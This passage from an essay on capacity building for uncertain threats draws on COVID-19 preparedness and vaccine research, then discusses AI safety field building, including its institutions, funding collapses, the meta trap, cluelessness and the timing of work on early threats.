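Public health experts had expected a pandemic for years without knowing which virus would cause it. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed the diseases it thought most in need of research, including SARS, MERS and "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease nobody had identified yet. SARS and MERS are caused by coronaviruses, and another coronavirus caused COVID-19, which appeared in late 2019. COVID-19 is the best test so far of the argument for building capacity, because people had foreseen the kind of threat but had mostly planned for a different form of it.

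### Plans for influenza

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Heather Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country entered 2020 with a reputation as one of the world's best prepared, a belief she called "dangerously mistaken".

The UK government's only pandemic strategy was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. Flu was a reasonable guess, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The strategy was also expected to be adaptable to a disease like SARS. But Hallett found that when COVID-19 came, the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it.

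Flu passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves contact tracers very little time. The planners therefore assumed that nobody could stop a new flu strain from spreading, and concentrated on coping with the sick. The original COVID-19 virus took closer to five days, long enough for fast tracing to work in some countries, but Britain had no testing and tracing system that it could expand quickly.

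Its emergency stockpile was also meant for flu. The antiviral drugs in it did nothing against a coronavirus, but the masks and gloves were as useful as they would have been in a flu pandemic. The stockpile held no gowns, and hospitals soon ran short of them.

Planning for flu explains only part of what went wrong. Officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016. Hallett also criticised many things that had nothing to do with the type of virus. Nobody had properly tested the strategy. Hospitals and social care ran close to capacity even in normal times, and high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable. A severe flu pandemic would have exposed most of these weaknesses too. Britain had a plan for flu but too little of the general capacity that would have helped against either virus.

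Some of the general capacity Britain did have adapted very well to COVID-19. Its national clinical research network already ran trials on many diseases, and in March 2020 doctors used it to start RECOVERY, a large trial of possible COVID-19 treatments. By June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

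In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. Researchers had spent a year answering 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They gave each country an overall score out of 100 and scores in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure.

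The Global Health Security Index used only public information, so a country could earn points for a plan whether or not it worked. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) gives the average score as 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first, with 83.5, and Britain came second. Fewer than 5 per cent of countries showed that they required a yearly test of their emergency operations centres.

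Early comparisons reflected badly on the preparedness scores. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. They found a correlation of 0.31 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship), so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The score no longer predicted deaths once the researchers allowed for other differences, above all age. Each extra percentage point in the share of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached a similarly negative conclusion for the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

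July 2020 was too early to judge whether preparedness had helped, because the death toll still depended heavily on where the virus had arrived first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and Britain for longer. The correlation between score and death rate began at 0.52, disappeared by the end of 2020, and had reached −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

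Countries also differed in how completely they recorded infections and deaths. By the end of 2021 they had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths, but *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts excess deaths, those beyond the number expected in normal times, at 18.2 million. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, countries with preparedness scores 10 per cent higher recorded infections about 15 per cent more completely. A well-prepared country could therefore look worse only because it kept better records.

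Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to correct for such problems. They estimated how many people in each of 177 countries had caught the virus by September 2021, and what share of them died. They then adjusted both figures for factors such as age, altitude and national income. None of their 12 measures of preparedness was meaningfully associated with either outcome.

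Trust was a better predictor than preparedness, at least for infections. The world might have had 13 per cent fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted their governments as much as Danes do, and 40 per cent fewer if they had trusted each other as much. These estimates hold only if trust itself prevents infections, but the difference may instead come from corruption and inequality, which tend to be higher in countries with little trust.

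The infection estimates are very rough in some places. For Afghanistan, the central figure was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111.

A year later Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, got a different result from 183 countries. They took each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 and divided them by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age:

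ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates.

A country with a young population can have few deaths per head but still more than expected for its age structure. The correlation between preparedness score and excess mortality was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths than their age structure would suggest. When income was also taken into account, five extra points on the index were associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.37), or about 12 per cent of the population-weighted average of 1.79.

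Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the GHS Index, which had 171 questions, including new ones on scaling up testing that might have given it the benefit of hindsight. The results were nearly identical with the 2019 edition.

More seriously, the association disappeared when the researchers replaced one set of estimated deaths with the WHO's or *The Economist*'s. Many poor countries do not record deaths reliably, so all three sets rely on models there, and the first set's estimates for low-scoring countries were generally two to three times the WHO's. The income-adjusted result also narrowly missed the strict threshold they had set to account for running 57 tests (a p-value of 0.0015 against a cut-off of 0.0009). Some of the researchers worked at NTI, which helped create the index.

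In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the guesswork by limiting their sample to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher preparedness scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was no longer statistically significant in most years. Much of the apparent benefit of preparedness may come from being a rich country with working institutions. Splitting a small sample also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the study doesn't show that preparedness was useless.

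Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of countries. That is probably because his data come mainly from richer countries, whose populations are all fairly old, whereas Ledesma's sample includes many poor countries with young populations.

In Ledesma's data, the index's measure of general government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, compared with only −0.11 for the number of trained epidemiologists and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The least specialised of these capacities was therefore the best predictor of mortality. Risk environment was also the only category whose association held with the other two sets of death estimates. These results fit the view that general institutions adapt well to specific threats, although effective governments differ from ineffective ones in many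 other ways that also affect health.

No index can capture everything that mattered. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* found fewer deaths than normal in only five places, all of them islands: Iceland, Australia, Singapore, New Zealand and Taiwan. The United States had the top score but came 41st out of 57 high-income countries on Ledesma's ratio. It had excellent laboratories, but early rules kept many of them from providing tests, and states followed different policies.

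### A vaccine in eleven months

Vaccine research gives stronger evidence for early capacity because we can trace which earlier work researchers used. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. On 2 December, 326 days after the genome's release, Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, and the United States authorised both vaccines later that month. The fastest vaccine to be developed before then, against mumps, took about four years.

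The designers could work so quickly because they already knew which part of the virus to target. After SARS appeared in 2002 and MERS in 2012, scientists learned that antibodies against the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, can block infection. But the spike changes shape when it attaches to a cell, and a vaccine works best if it exposes the immune system to the earlier shape.

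Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and their colleagues had met the same difficulty with RSV, a common respiratory virus that is not a coronavirus. In 2013 they held an RSV protein in its earlier shape, which produced much stronger antibodies in animals. They then tried to do the same with coronaviruses, and in 2017 published two small changes that stabilised the spike of the MERS virus. Both mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 contain the matching two changes.

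The method of delivery came from much more general research. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions that cells use to make proteins, so a vaccine maker can target a different virus by changing the instructions. Early versions caused too much inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the molecule's building blocks largely prevented it. The fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells came from work on RNA drugs, the first of which won approval in 2018 for a rare nerve disease.

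| Part of the effort | Earlier purpose | What else it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Spike protein as the target | SARS and MERS | Other coronaviruses |
| Changes that hold the spike in shape | MERS, following work on RSV | Other coronaviruses; the method suits some other viruses |
| Modified mRNA | Drugs and vaccines of many kinds | Any disease for which a suitable protein is known |
| Fatty particles | RNA drugs | Most RNA medicines |
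| Trial networks | HIV and other infections | Most vaccines and drugs |

Some work aimed at the wrong threat also helped. BioNTech had mostly worked on cancer, and its partnership with Pfizer began in 2018 as a project on flu vaccines. That project and Britain's unsuitable strategy were both based on the same forecast. But the two companies could redirect their team within weeks because an mRNA vaccine can be given a new sequence, while a stock of flu drugs could not be turned into anything else.

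The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 had shown that promising vaccines could remain unfinished because no company expected to profit from them. In January 2017 Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to fund vaccine development. CEPI began with vaccines against MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus, and also funded vaccine platforms that could be adapted to an unknown disease. On 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after scientists published the virus's genome, it announced funding for three COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's.

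Of the three vaccine candidates, Moderna's succeeded. The University of Queensland's produced antibodies, but its developers abandoned it because it also caused false positives on HIV tests. Inovio's never reached the market in the United States or Europe. CEPI did well to fund several candidates, because nobody could have known in January which would work.

It is harder to say how much time this preparation saved. On 30 December 2020 Britain authorised the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, which used a harmless chimpanzee virus to deliver an unmodified spike. A day later China approved one from Sinopharm, made by the old method of growing the virus and killing it. So people would probably have had some vaccine by early 2021 without mRNA or the two changes to the spike. The mRNA vaccines had an efficacy of about 95 per cent in their main trials, compared with 70 per cent in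 Oxford's first combined results, although the trials differed too much for an exact comparison. But CureVac's mRNA vaccine, which lacked the modified building block, reached only 48 per cent in a trial with newer variants.

Oxford's team was also prepared, since it had already run a human trial of a MERS vaccine that used the same chimpanzee virus. Its vaccine therefore isn't an example of what happens without early capacity.

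Money spent in 2020 also mattered. The US government committed more than $10 billion to vaccines, and companies built factories before they knew whether their products worked. Trial organisers recruited tens of thousands of people, partly through networks that had spent years testing HIV vaccines. The trials produced results quickly because the virus was common. A vaccine trial ends only when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccinated group with the control group, which can take years for a rare disease.

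Moderna spent two days designing its vaccine and 277 of its 342 days on human trials and waiting for US authorisation. Better platforms could hardly have shortened the design stage, so most of the remaining time to save is in testing and manufacture. By the time Britain authorised the first vaccine, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea built much of its capacity in response to its poor handling of MERS in 2015. A traveller brought the virus into the country, and it spread between hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Officials were slow to test people and at first refused to name the hospitals involved.

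Afterwards the government gave its disease control agency more staff and authority. It changed the law to let contact tracers use phone location and card payment data, and to let regulators quickly allow unapproved tests in an emergency. In December 2019 officials rehearsed their response to a mysterious pneumonia in a family returning from China, without knowing that one was about to appear.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had only four known cases, health officials met test manufacturers and promised them fast approval. They authorised the first test a week later. By March, laboratories could process more than 15,000 tests a day. By the end of the year, about 900 of South Korea's 52 million people had died of COVID-19, compared with more than 70,000 of Britain's 67 million.

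Preparation explains only part of that gap. South Koreans were also quick to wear masks, and the country's only land border is closed. But the speed of its testing came from the legal change, which would have helped against any disease that a laboratory test can detect. The tracing system was less general, because it suited a virus that spread in clusters and took several days to pass from one person to the next. It would have worked less well against flu. It also required people to accept a degree of surveillance that might have been hard to introduce elsewhere.

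### One virus, many countries

Researchers can compare 183 countries to see which capacities may have helped against COVID-19. But all of these countries faced the same virus, so planners can't learn from the comparison how the same capacities would do against a different disease, let alone a threat that isn't a disease.

If the next pandemic had been flu, Britain's stock of antiviral drugs might have saved many lives, and Hallett might have praised the strategy. Like Ord's imaginary safety researcher, the planners should be judged on the odds they accepted. If they thought flu was 70 per cent likely, they were right to prepare for it but wrong to prepare so little for the other 30 per cent, because a testing system that could be expanded would have helped in either case.

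Vaccine makers were lucky that the COVID-19 virus was a relatively easy target. Most people recover from the disease by making antibodies, so a vaccine only had to imitate what the body already does. HIV evades the immune system and mutates very quickly, and after four decades scientists still have no vaccine against it, even with modern vaccine platforms. If a virus like that had caused the pandemic, the same research would have achieved far less. Coronavirus specialists had also been studying close relatives of the new virus for 17 years, and researchers might know much less about the next pandemic virus.

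Unlike the country comparisons, the vaccine history establishes that earlier research helped, because we can trace particular discoveries from one use to another. Work on RSV helped with MERS, and work on MERS helped with COVID-19, although none of the scientists involved could have predicted the final threat.

### Since the pandemic

The US government has since withdrawn much of its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it cancelled a contract worth about $590 million for Moderna to develop vaccines against pandemic flu, including bird flu. In August it said it would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines do not protect well against upper airway infections and that the money should go to safer and broader alternatives.

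He had a point about infection, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But protection against severe illness lasted longer, and a government facing a new virus would also care about how soon it could have a vaccine. His department had already put $500 million into vaccines made from whole killed viruses, a method with a long record that requires manufacturers to grow large amounts of the virus first. Funding it alongside mRNA would have been a sensible way to avoid depending on one technology, but replacing mRNA with it gives up the platform that is easiest to redirect to a new virus. CEPI later agreed to help pay for testing Moderna's bird flu vaccine.

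WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of negotiation. Manufacturers that take part would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic data from new pathogens. Members left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they must adopt before the agreement can open for signature. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States took no part in the final talks and left the WHO in January 2026.

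Britain has moved in the other direction. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal built around an enterovirus, which is neither a flu virus nor a coronavirus. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the UK government also announced a review of its whole framework for responding to crises.

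## How can capacity building fail?

A government can dismantle capacity that has just proved useful, as the United States did when it cancelled much of its mRNA research. Capacity can also go wrong while people are still building it, because they might use it in ways that make the threat worse. The earlier test for choosing capacity, r × g × c > a, leaves out this risk because it assumes that people will use the capacity against the threat, more or less efficiently.

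### Did the AI safety movement speed up AI?

The people who first worried about advanced AI spent years persuading others that it could be extremely powerful. They drew talented researchers and rich donors to the subject, and some of them later built the technology.

Asya Bergal, who makes grants for capacity building at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) that people underrate this kind of work. One reader replied that three leading AI companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were loosely speaking products of it. If they count, the reader thought, capacity building "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

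Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes the charge in detail in *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026). Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they prefer. They meant this to make models do what people want, but it also made the models much better products. Evaluators preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 with over a hundred times as many parameters. ChatGPT used the same kind of training, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into the field. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020.

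Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good dialogues. Ngo thinks the comparison with GPT-3 counts against this. He also criticizes a common excuse among safety researchers, that if they did not advance AI, someone else would, because that someone was often another safety researcher at a rival company.

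Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found the charge plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everything else it led to, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously. Another participant in the discussion thought that without the movement, the world would be "facing these risks more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare".

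The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without the movement. If other companies would have built the same systems two years later, with hardly any safety researchers, the movement's benefits may have outweighed the loss of those two years. If they would have taken ten years longer, the benefits probably did not outweigh the loss. Ngo has good evidence about who did the work, but much less about how long it would have taken someone else to do it. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

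New recruits probably speed up AI less than the early ones did, because so many others now work on it. One participant in the discussion imagined 10,000 people making AI more capable and 1,000 making it safer. If a training programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, sends more of its alumni into safety than capabilities. Participants' figures range from eight safety jobs for each capabilities job to more than thirty.

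This arithmetic treats safety and capabilities as separate kinds of work, but Ngo thinks they no longer are. If the 500 new safety researchers discover a technique that makes capabilities researchers more than 43 per cent more productive, the ratio will be worse than before the programme began. The jobs recruits take therefore matter as much as the number of recruits. Habryka's rough test is whether a programme puts people where they are rewarded for building more powerful systems or for helping others understand the situation accurately.

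### Guessing what will be scarce

A planner who builds capacity because she can't forecast the threat still has to forecast what people will be short of when it comes.

In AI safety, money is now easier to find than people who can spend it well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (Muehlhauser 2025), the same funder reported that most of the activities it would like to support had no significant project pursuing them, mainly because few promising applicants came forward. Coefficient Giving has a reason to stress the shortage because it is recruiting, but if it is right, a supporter who spent the past decade saving money has built up the resource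 the field now needs least.

Training people could also prove to be a mistake. One reader of Bergal's post expected that perhaps half of those who start in AI safety in the next year would never become as good at research as AI systems. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the danger, so newcomers could still be useful. Both are forecasts about AI, and planners build capacity in the hope of not needing such forecasts.

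Still, shortages are easier to foresee than threats. A planner can see which jobs stay vacant and change the capacity she builds, without knowing when the threat will come. A mistake also does less harm, because a researcher can become a grantmaker and savings can pay for training. In the test, misjudging the shortage lowers the conversion rate, c, whereas targeted work on the wrong threat may achieve nothing.

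How quickly people can fill a gap depends on the job. Bergal has often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved. But Marius Hobbhahn, one of her success stories, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and founded the safety organisation Apollo Research only after finishing MATS in 2023. If founders typically take that long, noticing a shortage of them five years before a threat arrives leaves too little time to develop new ones.

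### Decay, drift and collapse

Ord expected recruiting to produce large returns, but he warned against growing as fast as possible. Rapid growth could dilute a movement, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. He considered lowering the risk of collapse a particularly important kind of self-improvement.

A small yearly risk of closing adds up over the long periods that capacity builders plan for. An organisation with a 3 per cent chance of closing each year has only a 40 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. Cutting the yearly risk to 2 per cent raises that to 55 per cent. If the organisation is useful only at the end, that cut does as much good on average as making the organisation a third larger.

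Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt surveyed his colleagues, at Oxford in 2005. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy in 2020 stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, when public interest in its main subjects was higher than ever.

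The Future of Humanity Institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), blames its closure on "gradual suffocation" by the faculty (quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*). Anders Sandberg, who worked there, warns that his account is not unbiased. The report concludes that the institute may have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* notes. A planner who ignores this kind of upkeep will overestimate how much of an institution's value will remain when the threat comes.

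Some of the institute's capacity survived. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there, had already become independent, and the researchers kept their skills and ideas. People can leave a failing institution and take much of its value with them, so it helps if they have somewhere else to go.

A funder's money can disappear within a year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's whole team resigned, expecting that it would be unable to honour many of its grants, according to Fortune (2022). Some recipients never got their money, and others tried to return what they had received before anyone could order them to, according to ABI (2023), which summarises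 a Reuters report. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

Much of this money was meant to build more capacity. Fortune found that the fund had given $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million to Longview, which two of the fund's leading figures advised. The movement's finances and reputation both suffered. Bankman-Fried was himself a recruit, whom MacAskill had introduced as a student to the idea of earning a lot in order to give it away. If the movement counts recruits' donations as a benefit of recruiting, it must also count the damage from his case as a harm.

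Diversification reduces the damage from losing a donor. A movement with ten donors who give equal amounts loses a tenth of its income when one fails, unless the failure scares off the other nine. That is a real danger when the donors all know one another and invest in the same industry.

Capacity can also survive but drift towards another purpose. In Ngo's account, "alignment research" once meant trying to make AI pursue the right goals, but gradually came to include work that any company would do to improve its product. The number of people with that job title could grow tenfold while work on the original problem hardly changed. This drift would show up in a count of the work itself, but not in a count of staff or money.

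### The meta trap

Capacity building can fail if everyone recruits others, who recruit others in turn, and nobody has worked on the threat by the time it arrives. Peter Wildeford described a version of this danger in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (Wildeford 2015). If working on a good cause is valuable, persuading several people to work on it seems better, and persuading several people to recruit others seems better still. Taken too far, this reasoning produces a movement that is very good at expanding but not at helping anyone.

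Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied in *Why we need more meta* that most people who do such work already know these arguments, so it doesn't follow that they are doing too much of it. He is right that the risk of a trap isn't evidence that anyone has fallen into it. In 2026, only about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff were on its capacity team. *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (Shah, 2016) added more traps to the list. It is also hard to work out what would have happened without the recruiters. If a student attends a talk, reads a book and joins a group before choosing her career, three organisations may each claim her as their success.

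A group can avoid recruiting for too long by deciding in advance when to stop. Suppose 100 people know that a threat will arrive in thirty years. If they all start direct work immediately, they complete 3,000 person-years of it. If they spend twenty years recruiting and grow by 10 per cent a year, about 740 people then have ten years to work, and they complete about 7,400 person-years. But if they recruit for 29 years, about 1,800 people have one year left and complete only about 1,800 person-years, fewer than if nobody had recruited.

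With N people at the start, continuous growth at rate g and a threat in year T, a group that switches in year s completes

N × e^(gs) × (T − s)

person-years. This is highest when T − s = 1/g. The group should therefore switch once its growth rate multiplied by the number of years left falls to 1. At 10 per cent growth that means ten years before the threat, and at 25 per cent, four years.

If the date is unknown, the same rule applies to the expected number of years left, but following it can mean the group never starts the work. Suppose the threat has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. The expected wait is always about twenty years, so at 10 per cent growth the product is always 2, and another year of recruiting always looks worthwhile.

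But growth eventually slows, and in this example the group should switch to direct work once growth falls below 5 per cent a year. When measuring growth, the group has to count only recruits who will do direct work and would not have done it otherwise.

The rule is crude because it has everyone switch at once. It makes sense for some people to do direct work throughout, in case the threat comes early. As Ord noted, their work also helps with recruiting.

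### What led people into the field?

None of this matters much if recruiters don't change what people do. The main evidence that they do comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy.

In autumn 2020 Eli Rose and Claire Zabel surveyed 217 people for Open Philanthropy, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. They invited mainly people whom they or their advisers expected to do especially valuable work. They asked about influences in several ways and built several measures of impact from the answers. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit that respondents gave to 34 listed influences, books and other writing 20 to 30 per cent, and local groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 per cent. When respondents could also credit individual people, those individuals received about 30 per cent of the credit.

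Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. The differences were much smaller, although four university groups (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received about half of the credit given to groups.

In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to name their four most important influences without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 11 per cent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety.

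These answers make it hard to believe that field building has no effect, but they don't establish how large the effect is. The respondents were people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. Rose acknowledged that the 2020 survey captured little about people who turned away from the field, so it could have missed programmes that put off more people than they attracted. Respondents also had to guess what had caused their choices. Someone who credits a university group might have read the same books a year later and chosen the same career. If half of the 60 per cent would have entered the field anyway, the programmes made the difference for only 30 per cent. Some respondents may also have wanted to please a funder that could pay for their next project.

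80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in AI after advanced language models appeared, but judges that the field would have grown much less without active recruiting. That may well be true, though 80,000 Hours is one of the recruiters and so has a stake in the claim. A programme with more good applicants than places could provide better evidence by choosing among those applicants at random. Researchers could then compare the careers of those it admitted with those it turned away.

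Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how many people entered the field, not whether their work made a catastrophe less likely or would make the world better in the very long run.

### Does more capacity make the far future better?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can answer that last question. Hilary Greaves set out the problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which could change which children they conceive and so who lives and dies for centuries. But we have no more reason to expect these effects to be good than bad, so we can treat the possibilities as cancelling out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should worry us.

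She is more troubled by complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets, for example, save children from malaria, but they may also change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this would be good for later generations and that it would be bad. We can't assume that these arguments cancel out, because nothing suggests that they are equally strong. A range of probabilities may describe our uncertainty better than a single number.

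Andreas Mogensen took this further in *Maximal Cluelessness* by considering a rule that permits an option unless another does better under every probability in the range. If we are clueless enough about long-run effects, the rule permits a donor to give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that prevents malaria. Mogensen concluded that we lack a convincing theory of decisions that gives weight to long-run effects, reflects how uncertain we are about them and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists.

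Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss consequences that we can at least describe. Anthony DiGiovanni adds those that nobody has thought of yet, along with those we can picture only vaguely, such as "humans settle space". He calls this unawareness. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025), he argues that it prevents us from ranking actions by their total effect on everyone, everywhere. He later restated the argument as three premises in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026):

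1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner would judge its total consequences better.
2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. For any two actions open to us, our picture is too coarse.

If all three are true, concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to prefer one action over another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

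In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a project makes a future under rogue AI less likely. It moves 10 percentage points of probability from that future to a benevolent one, but also moves 1 point to a malevolent one, which is worse than rogue AI. If B, R and M are the values of the benevolent, rogue and malevolent futures, the project changes the expected value by

0.10 × (B − R) − 0.01 × (R − M).

The project does harm if the gap between R and M is more than ten times the gap between B and R. Suppose it could be anywhere from one to twenty times as large, and we have no grounds for choosing a figure. The project is then worth between +0.09 and −0.10, in units of the gap between B and R. This differs from a tie, which a tiny extra benefit would break. Adding a benefit of 0.01 here only shifts the range to between +0.10 and −0.09, and we still can't say whether the project is good.

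DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to capacity. Movement building and political influence affect so much else that we can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The dispute over AI companies is the sort of case he means. Quieter methods, such as saving money or doing research without publicising it, also have side effects. For example, other people might copy the saver and neglect something urgent. He accepts that our successors may know more and choose better by their own standards, but we have to use what we know now to judge the effects of empowering them. They also can't repair every mistake, since some damage will be permanent before they understand it.

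Option value has a partial defence. A planner who learns more before choosing between projects A and B can still choose A, so learning first looks safe even if she has no idea what she will discover. But this works only if A stays available on the same terms and the learning has no large side effects. The argument therefore supports a short study before an irreversible decision much better than thirty years of movement building. It also assumes that she should trust her better-informed future self. Some philosophers consider this a basic principle of rational choice, but DiGiovanni replies that it gives her no information about which option has better consequences.

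Critics reject different premises, so their advice differs. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a 2026 reply, rejects the demand to compare total welfare and starts with the reasons for and against a particular action. A donor could then support a malaria charity because it saves children, and set aside effects she can't assess. DiGiovanni answers that she could divide up the effects differently and get different advice. He also notes that the approach arguably favours causes with near-term benefits, so it is an awkward way to defend capacity building for the far future.

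Others reject the second premise and insist on a best guess. Adam Elga argues that people who refuse to settle on one probability can pass up free money. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Neither is clearly good on its own, so she may refuse both, although together they guarantee her $5. Defenders of ranges reply that she should plan the two bets together. The objection therefore depends on whether a rational person may let earlier choices affect later ones. Someone persuaded by Elga can keep building capacity, but her guess has to include every far-fetched consideration, even those that are hard to assess.

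The third premise depends on how well we understand the world. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another 2026 reply, objects that it is unclear when a best guess stops being good enough. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement when we understand how an action works and have succeeded repeatedly in similar cases. We have neither that understanding nor that record of success when the goal is to improve the total welfare of all beings across the cosmos.

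People with more limited goals may have better evidence that building capacity will help. A health minister who wants fewer people to die in the next pandemic knows how vaccines work and can look back on several decades in which earlier research helped. The minister has good reason to fund vaccine research even if DiGiovanni is right about the far future. DiGiovanni's argument is a much bigger problem for people who build capacity because of what it might do for humanity over millions of years.

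## What if the threat might come soon?

A health minister who trains epidemiologists for the next pandemic is assuming it won't start before they qualify. Ord made a similar assumption in 2014 when he advised people to build capacity first, since the forecasts he relied on put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt, replying a year later, did not dispute Ord's reasons for building capacity early, but he thought uncertainty about the date was a reason to do more targeted work straight away.

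If AI arrives in fifty years, many people will have had a chance to make it safe, including some who are not born yet. If it arrives in ten, only people who are already working or about to start can help. People alive today could therefore do a large share of all the work ever done on an early threat, but only a small share on a late one.

Preparations for a distant threat can also be wasted if another disaster strikes first. For both reasons, Cotton-Barratt thought that, other things being equal, people should favour early work and threats that might come early.

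### Why work on an early threat counts for more

His first model starts from our uncertainty about how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose it might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 years of one researcher's work, and the answer is equally likely to lie in each of the three tenfold steps in that range. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds a third to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. But the first step takes 900 researcher-years and the last takes 90,000, so a year of work in the first step adds, on average, a hundred times as much as a year in the last.

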